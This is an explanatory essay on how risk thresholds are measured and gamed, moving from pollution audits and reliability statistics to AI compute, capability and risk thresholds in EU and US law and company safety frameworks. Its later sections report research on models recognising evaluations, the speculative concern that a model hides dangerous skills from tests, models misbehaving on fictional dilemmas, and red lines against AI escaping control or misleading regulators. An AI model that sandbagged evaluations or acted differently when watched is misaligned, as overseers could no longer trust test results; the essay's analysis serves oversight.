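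The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the old system. J-PAL, the research network that the economists belong to, reports this as a 28% cut in emissions. The clearest reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raise the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest readings. They think those readings are genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

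The share of readings within the legal limit rose by under three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so the dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, but many of them still broke the law. An official who tracked only the compliance rate would have concluded that the reform had failed.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also had good reason to expect the changes to depend on one another. If plants could choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with repeat readings. If a central fund paid auditors well but nobody checked their work, they could take both the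 fee and a bribe.

In 2015 Gujarat extended the random assignment of auditors to the whole state, using software so that neither the auditor nor the regulator can choose who audits a plant. The trial covered only one industry-heavy state, so the size of its effect may not carry over to other places. But many checkers depend on fees from those they check, as the body that appraised New Zealand's cladding did. A drafter can at least decide who selects the checkers, who pays them and who reviews their work.

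### What a clean record can show

Even an honest tester with a perfect set of results can rule out only failures above a certain frequency. If a product fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

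After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the risk of failure is about 1 in 100 per trial. A higher risk would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or 82 years at one a day. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials. The bound applies only to the conditions tested.

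A firm can also game the bound by choosing which trials to report. Suppose its product's true risk is exactly at the limit, so that a full set of trials has a 5% chance of coming out clean. If the firm can run 20 sets and submit the best, it has a 64% chance of getting a clean one. The regulator therefore needs to know about every trial, which is easier if the firm has to register each one before starting it.

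Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit by a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failure, then for that observer the program has an even chance of running another *t* hours without failure. The observer would therefore have to watch for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to have even odds of a further billion hours without failure. After a 1,000-hour test, the chance of a further million hours without failure is about 0.1%.

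Fixing faults as they appear does not remove the need for long tests. In data from one command and control system, the average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units as engineers found and fixed faults. Reaching the first average took a total testing time 22 times as long as that average, and reaching the second took 70 times as long. The common faults turn up first, and each one that remains is harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, and only another long run of the program can give confidence that it hasn't.

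An engineer may have other grounds for confidence, such as a development method that has worked before. But for someone who began with no opinion of the method, ten successes in ten projects still leave about a 1 in 12 chance that the next project will fall short. Mathematical proof can justify more confidence in some properties of a program, and computers can check far more of these proofs now than in 1993. But a proof still applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

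Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could demonstrate very high reliability in complex software until it had been used for a long time, even if the designers had achieved it. Engineering standards partly reflect this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

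### Risk goals for aircraft and reactors

Aviation and nuclear regulators nevertheless set failure-rate goals far lower than any test could confirm. The best-known aviation goal is that a catastrophic failure condition should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Such a low rate is defensible because an aircraft has many critical systems and, by a calculation Littlewood and Strigini cite, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years.

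In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for people living near a reactor, should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The agency's working benchmark is one case of serious core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. Confirming it by the 3/*n* rule would take 30,000 reactor-years without serious core damage. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 in total, and at least five have suffered serious core damage. That record covers many old and very different designs, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular new reactor meets the benchmark.

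Engineers therefore predict the risk. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the accidents that could happen, trace the combinations of events that could cause each one, and multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 100. The chance of losing all power in a given year is then

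1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000,

ten times better than the benchmark. The engineers can estimate each number on the left from ordinary experience, even though nobody has ever seen this reactor lose all its power.

This method does not suit software well, because software fails through design mistakes rather than wear. The aviation goal of one in a billion left out software faults. Certification guidance at the time set no numerical limit for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. It asked for good development practice and documentation instead. Aviation regulators still assess software mainly this way.

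### How a prediction can be gamed

The reactor calculation assumes that the two generators fail independently. If one in ten failures of the first generator has a cause that also stops the second, such as a flood, the risk rises to about 1 in 9,000, and the reactor misses the benchmark. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators at once. Software backups can also fail together. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that one will still work if another fails, but experiments found that the versions often fail at the same time, partly because some inputs are hard for every team to handle.

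An operator who wants to pass can therefore choose a favourable assumption without changing any measurements. This need not be dishonest, since a model involves many judgements. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead give the example of how people will react to a fire alarm. As a model grows more complex, fewer outsiders can follow it, so the regulator may accept the operator's analysis too readily.

Littlewood and Strigini describe a way to allow for wrong assumptions in a model. An assessor estimates the chance that an assumption is wrong and supposes that the system will fail if it is. If a model predicts a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that a key assumption is false, the cautious estimate is about 1 in 100, and the model's figure hardly affects it. This may be too pessimistic, since a system doesn't always fail when an assumption is false. But even if only one false assumption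 in 100 leads to failure, the risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the prediction. A regulator given a very low risk estimate should therefore first ask how sure anyone can be of the model.

Draft British nuclear guidance from 1991 barred operators from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. An operator who needed a lower risk had to add a separate safety system. Such a cap removes most of the reward for an optimistic software model, though the argument then shifts to whether the two systems are really separate.

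A regulator can also require tests of the assumptions that are easy to test. Showing that a generator fails at most one time in 100 takes about 300 starts without a failure, which staff could collect in two and a half years by starting each of ten similar generators once a month. Routine starts would not reveal that all ten generators stand below the flood line, but an inspector walking round the site might notice.

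## What do today's AI thresholds measure?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States rely mostly on things a developer can count or test before releasing a model, such as the amount of computation used to train it. Those quantities matter only because they are thought to indicate how much harm the model could do. The laws have no equivalent of aviation's goal of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

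### Four kinds of threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes between thresholds based on training compute, capabilities and risk. Some scientists also propose "red lines" that no AI system should cross, whatever its safeguards.

| Threshold | What someone measures | What it stands for | Usual role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | What the model can do, and so how dangerous it may be | Selects models for closer scrutiny |
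| Capability | Results on tests | What the model could do in real use, and so how dangerous it may be | Triggers extra safeguards |
| Risk | Nothing directly; analysts estimate it | The probability and severity of harm | Guides decisions about release |
| Red line | Results on tests, or observed behaviour | A capability or action that no safeguard makes acceptable | Stops development or use |

*Compute* is the easiest to measure. A developer trains a model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. A common estimate of the operations required is

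6 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where a token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the threshold of 10²⁵ in European law and below the 10²⁶ that American lawmakers prefer. The developer can work out the total before training starts, but a model trained on better data may be more capable than another with the same total.

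*Capability* is more closely related to harm. To measure it, testers give the model questions or tasks, or run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. But risk also depends on things outside the model. Koessler and colleagues point out that a model that helps scientists develop medicines may also help terrorists develop toxins, but that the danger depends on how many terrorists want to use it, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared.

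*Risk* thresholds come closest to the purpose but, unlike the engine-power rule for aircraft, they lack a reliable test procedure.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces five *red lines* that a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed in March 2024. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, "unduly increase its power and influence", substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. The fifth line forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four. Some of these lines concern what a system can do and others what it actually does, so they need different tests. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" also leave a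 lot to judgement, as does the railway rule against vegetation that becomes a fire hazard.

### Using risk to set capability thresholds

A capability threshold does not show how much danger it allows. Koessler and colleagues therefore propose working backwards from a risk threshold in three steps:

1. A government or company decides how much risk is acceptable. For example, it might decide that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.
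2. Analysts build a risk model, which traces the steps from the AI model's capabilities to the harm.
3. They use it to find the capabilities at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

Suppose the limit is an added 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people, and analysts expect two groups a year to attempt one. The AI model can then add about 0.05 percentage points to each group's chance of success without exceeding the limit. If safeguards stop nine in ten groups from getting its help, it can add 0.5 points for a group that does get through. The capability threshold is the skill level at which testers expect the model to provide that much help. But if 20 groups a year make the attempt, this threshold allows ten times the intended risk, and testing the model would not reveal the mistake.

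Besides a number, a risk threshold has to specify the period, the places and the kinds of harm that count. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which is close to the sum of the old ones. For AI, someone must also decide what to compare the model with. If each developer counts only the risk its model adds to what competitors' models already allow, every developer could justify a dangerous release by pointing to the others.

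Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for starting from risk. A risk threshold concerns harm, so it does not restrict capabilities that turn out to be harmless. Measuring different risks in deaths or dollars helps a company avoid being unintentionally stricter about cyberattacks than about biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. A risk threshold also leaves the company free to find better safeguards, which is the usual argument for outcome standards.

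Koessler and colleagues argue against relying on risk thresholds mainly because nobody can yet estimate AI risks well. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have the intelligence about attackers. Industries also disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the permitted yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Once a company can no longer change the threshold, it also has more reason to change its risk estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking each about only one stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it.

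They conclude that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds, and that companies should rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They also say that, for now, neither the capability thresholds nor the decision to release a model should depend on a risk estimate alone. This is a reasonable response to poor estimates, but it also lets a company keep a capability threshold that is estimated to allow too much risk, if the company has good reason to distrust the estimate.

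### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A recital, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and counts fine-tuning and producing synthetic training data as well as the main training run.

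*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can challenge the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ on other grounds, so training just below the threshold does not guarantee avoiding designation. The threshold is therefore evidence about capabilities, much as the EPA's carbon monoxide guideline is evidence about a defeat device. The Commission must also amend the threshold when technology makes this necessary.

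Crossing 10²⁵ is legal but brings duties to test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Most of the developers concerned have signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

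The Code allows a developer to release a model only if its systemic risks are "acceptable", but it does not define an acceptable level. The developer defines its own tiers of risk, which must be measurable and refer to capabilities. At least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. The developer describes the safeguards that each tier requires and explains why they make the risk acceptable. It also adds a safety margin to allow for errors such as weak elicitation, where testers fail to bring out the model's full capabilities.

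The developer may choose how much risk to accept but must do so in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this timing critical because it prevents a developer from changing its risk tolerance shortly before a release. The Code therefore works largely as a management-based rule, like the US food safety rules, even though its aim is an outcome.

The developer also runs most of the tests, but outsiders can check some of the work. The developer must send the EU's AI Office all relevant results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. After release, it must normally give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The risk estimate can be a word, such as "moderate" or "critical", which is harder to check than a number.

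The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission. Under *Article 101*, in the Commission's text, intentional or negligent breaches can lead to fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

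The Commission says it will use these powers when its "technical compliance dialogues" with developers are not enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

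### Deaths and dollars in the state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for and manage catastrophic risk, and must report serious incidents to the state.

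The law defines catastrophic risk by the amount of harm a model could contribute to. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

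Of the two parts of a risk threshold, severity and probability, this definition quantifies only severity. It describes probability with the words "foreseeable" and "material". A developer that puts the chance of such an incident at 1 in 10,000 cannot tell from the definition whether that is too high. The single-incident condition also excludes harm that builds up gradually. A thousand separate cyberattacks that each destroy $2 million of property would cause $2 billion in damage without meeting the definition.

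The definition also doesn't determine whether a developer may release a model. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its own models and publishes a framework describing what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a framework, breaks its own framework, makes false statements or does not report an incident. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year.

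According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois, like California, built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice California's number, but the state later amended it to follow California more closely. Both numbers mark the scale of disaster the laws address, and neither came from an estimate of what society can tolerate.

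### Three federal proposals

Congress was still considering national rules in late 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July, would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says that an under secretary in the Department of Commerce could change this threshold by rule. Large developers would publish a framework with their own thresholds for catastrophic risk and report safety incidents. The very largest would also have to retain independent verification organisations licensed by the under secretary to assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards continually.

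Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, and would let states adopt stronger rules. It also includes an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said officials could use the power against models that "pose a serious and immediate danger", which is a broad standard rather than a precise rule.

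Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took the opposite approach in a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October. The bill would turn California's definition of catastrophic risk into a test for blocking a model. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

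Independent evaluators, registered with the Department of Commerce, would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as this did not affect their independence. An evaluator that found such a danger would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal body could suspend the model.

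TechSpot jokes that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths would apparently be fine. Any numerical limit excludes harm just below it, but this one is also misleadingly precise, because no evaluator can predict whether a future attack would kill 49 people or 51. In court, the parties would dispute whether the model could cause a disaster at all, and how likely one was. The government would bear the burden of proof, whereas the EPA's defeat-device rule puts it on the manufacturer.

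The proposals and laws differ most in what happens once a model crosses the line:

| Rule | Line | Who sets it | Who measures | What crossing it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | EU legislators; the Commission can amend it | Developer | Duties to assess and reduce risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Capability tiers | Developer | Developer, with some outside checks | More safeguards, or no release |
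| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | State legislature | Developer | Duties to publish and report |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ operations | Congress; an official can amend it | Developer | Duties to publish and report, and outside checks for the largest developers |
| Anthropic's draft | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Congress | Evaluators the developer may pay | A judge may block the release |

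### The companies' own thresholds

Most of these laws depend on thresholds that developers write for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published capability thresholds by then. All three have one for help with biological weapons, and the versions they published in 2025 show how differently they word it:

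- *Anthropic's* Responsible Scaling Policy asks whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons in the same threshold.
- *OpenAI's* Preparedness Framework asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021.
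- *Google DeepMind's* Frontier Safety Framework asks whether a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

OpenAI's comparison with 2021 keeps the baseline from rising when a competitor releases a stronger model, which partly addresses the problem of developers pointing to one another. Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk threshold, because expected harm combines probability with severity. None of the three sets a number for how much help is too much. In the chain from purpose to consequence, each company has written an outcome statement, but its testers have to supply the measure. A tester might count how many novices complete a laboratory task with the model's help, but someone still has to decide how many successes amount to "significant" or "meaningful" help.

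Crossing a threshold usually requires stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. Schuett and colleagues note that the 2025 versions of all three frameworks also contained commitments to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Each company decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold and can rewrite the threshold later.

### What experts think of thresholds

Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

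| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outside parties should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| Thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law | 1.20 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
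| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Of the 98 statements, the one on external verification had the highest average and the one on companies alone setting thresholds had the lowest. Participants preferred panels that include governments, companies, researchers and the public (1.08). The EU's Code, published the following July, instead let each developer choose its own risk tiers.

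Opinions differed most on whether any thresholds should use training compute. Participants outside the private sector tended to agree that compute could identify models for further scrutiny (0.79), while company employees tended to disagree slightly (−0.17). They were also less worried about the limits of current tests. Only about a fifth of participants worked in the private sector, so these differences are based on a small group. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, 25 called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and 26 wanted other kinds of threshold alongside it.

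The survey is a better guide to how experts compare different thresholds than to whether they want thresholds at all. It included no direct question about whether they want them, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The answers also predate the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The experts only moderately supported Koessler and colleagues' proposal to use risk thresholds when setting capability thresholds (0.56). They agreed more strongly that risk thresholds should inform release decisions (1.22). They were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, with an average of 0.00.

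## How can an AI threshold be met while the risk remains?

A company that writes its own capability threshold usually also runs the tests and interprets the results. It can therefore stay below the threshold without making its model any safer. It could use any of the six routes to proxy satisfaction, though the evidence for them is uneven. Developers have tested many versions of a model in private and published the score they preferred, and companies have rewritten their thresholds or weakened the consequences of crossing them. Models can often distinguish tests from real use, but the concern that a model might hide a dangerous skill from a company's threshold test is still mostly speculative.

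### Weak elicitation

A model's test results can depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to bring out its full capabilities. In an old example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one kind of memory fault in a cybersecurity test. When another project gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% over several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart use this case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) to argue that a test can show that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but can never show that it has no more.

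Developers normally want high scores, but when a high score in a dangerous skill brings extra duties, they have less reason to improve a weak test. Attackers want to draw out as much of the skill as they can. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse if they were better than any attacker at finding dangerous capabilities. Testers may have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training, but they lose those advantages if someone steals the model's parameters or the developer publishes them.

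The number of attempts a model gets can decide the test result. Google DeepMind gave its models between 10 and 200 attempts at each cybersecurity challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). If a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, the test has an 18% chance of revealing the skill with 10 attempts and a 98% chance with 200. An attacker who can easily retry can use the skill even if the test missed it.

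These cases show that tests can badly underestimate a model. They don't show that any developer has weakened a test on purpose.

### Choosing which scores to publish

The best evidence of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical formula turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests. They found that the organisers let a few companies test several private versions of a model at once and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

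To see how much this could raise a score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The 17-point difference was due to chance and fell within each score's margin of error of about 21 points. If that margin is the usual 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would score, on average, about 22 points above its true level. Real versions also differ in quality, so a company can gain more by choosing among them. For example, two versions of a second model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

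Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they measured Meta's opportunity to choose among them, not how much it gained by doing so. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. No law depends on a Chatbot Arena score. A developer facing a threshold for dangerous capabilities would want to publish its lowest result instead of its highest, and the study provides no evidence about that case.

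A related problem arises when the tested version is not the released one. Kingspan, for example, went on citing an old fire test after it had changed its insulation board. In AI, Google DeepMind ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and outside testers also used an earlier version. The company disclosed this, judged that the final version was not materially more capable, and ran some extra tests as a precaution. That is reasonable for a product that changes every few weeks, but it relies on the developer's judgement of what counts as a material change.

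### Training towards the test

Singh and colleagues also trained a model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of this data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test built to resemble the leaderboard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. A developer can also train on test material by accident. OpenAI disclosed in its report on GPT-4 that several standard tests had got into the training data, as Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) point out in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*.

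Something similar happens when developers train models to behave well. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes experiments that tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas. Training the models directly on similar dilemmas improved their scores on that test, but not on separate audits of their behaviour.

Broader training carried over better to other situations. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude also helped, as did training on stories of AIs behaving well. Two models can therefore get similar scores on a safety test for different reasons, and a regulator who sees only the scores can't tell which model will behave well elsewhere.

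### What the tests leave out

Companies test for the dangers they have listed. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, warned that several models could each stay below a threshold but be catastrophic in combination, for example if an attacker used a different model for each part of a plan. Kasirzadeh was pointing out a gap in the definitions, not reporting an actual incident.

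There is firmer evidence that developers and regulators neglect what happens after release. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that tests before release had become more sophisticated while monitoring of models in use remained underdeveloped. Without that monitoring, nobody can check whether the earlier tests predicted how models behave in use.

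A threshold also gives a developer little reason to improve a model that is just below it. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches none of its "critical capability levels" counts as acceptable to release, however narrowly it falls short. The company still kept some safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro against cyberattacks and weapons, although it judged that the model had not reached the critical level for either. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also adds lower "tracked" levels for some dangers, which makes the change at the critical level less abrupt.

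### Google's new cyber threshold

Google DeepMind changed its threshold for help with cyberattacks on 22 September 2025, two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro.

| | Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), February | Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), September |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact attacks | The model cuts the attacker's overall cost at least tenfold | The model gives enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
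| Attacks on poorly defended organisations | The model drastically cuts the cost of a complete attack | No separate threshold |

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) say the company "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest safeguards. The Gemini report adds that under the new method, the company assesses the harm a model might cause in the real world, not only its capabilities. This is a good reason for the change, because expected harm is closer to the purpose of the threshold than an attacker's costs are. But expected harm is also harder to check, because "severe scale" has no number, whereas an outsider could at least argue about whether a cost had fallen tenfold.

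Google DeepMind changed its tests too. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the old set, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. That score put it above an "alert threshold", a sign that a model may be approaching the critical level. The company then used a new set of 13 challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and the company concluded that it had not reached the critical level.

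A harder test was necessary because the old one has little room left to measure improvement in a model that solves 11 of its 12 challenges. But the new test has only 13 challenges. If they were a random sample of realistic attacks, a model that could complete a fifth of such attacks would have about a 5% chance of failing all 13.

Watchorn and Frederiksen, board members of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, argue that Gemini 3 Pro may have crossed the old threshold and that only the definition kept it below the new one. They add, correctly, that outsiders cannot distinguish a real improvement in safety from a change of category. Google DeepMind used its challenges to estimate how much the model would cut an attacker's costs, but published no figure, so nobody else can apply the old tenfold test. The missing figure does not prove that the model would have failed that test,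 and a high score on the old challenges had only ever triggered a closer look.

The change had a clearer effect on the warning for biological and other weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, reached the alert threshold under the old framework, and for a time Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on one biology test and about the same on another, yet it did not reach the alert threshold under the new framework. Google DeepMind describes the new framework as better calibrated to real-world harm, which may be true, and it kept its safeguards in place.

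The 2026 version keeps the September wording for cyberattacks. It also lets Google DeepMind move an alert threshold after a model crosses it, provided that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. The company can also take competitors into account, and may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk if a similar one with weak safeguards is already public.

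### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

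Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unilateral commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which are explicitly not "hard commitments". The company must also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, though the company's models did not yet require this in February 2026.

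In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- *The thresholds were ambiguous.* Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
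- *The political climate had changed.* Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to give priority to competitiveness and growth.
- *One company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone.* Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. It says it could instead have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Withdrawing the commitment openly is better than quietly weakening a definition, because outsiders can see what the company gave up. The withdrawal also shows the limits of a voluntary promise. Anthropic was able to add the safeguards for its third level in 2025 without undue burden, but it dropped the commitment before reaching the levels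 at which it would have been hardest to keep.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. The policy had always allowed for revision, so whether they are right depends on whether a promise counts as a commitment if its author can rewrite it. By 26 May, Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy.

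These revisions show that a company can comply with its current policy while carrying a risk that an earlier version would have required it to address. In 2024 Kasirzadeh feared that companies would manipulate thresholds to make their models look less risky. Neither revision proves such a motive, since both companies had plausible reasons for their changes.

### Can models recognise a test?

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell a test from real use. Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts of AI models at work, from 61 sources, and asked nine leading models which came from tests and which from real use.

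The researchers scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The best model reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, in which an AI uses tools over many steps.

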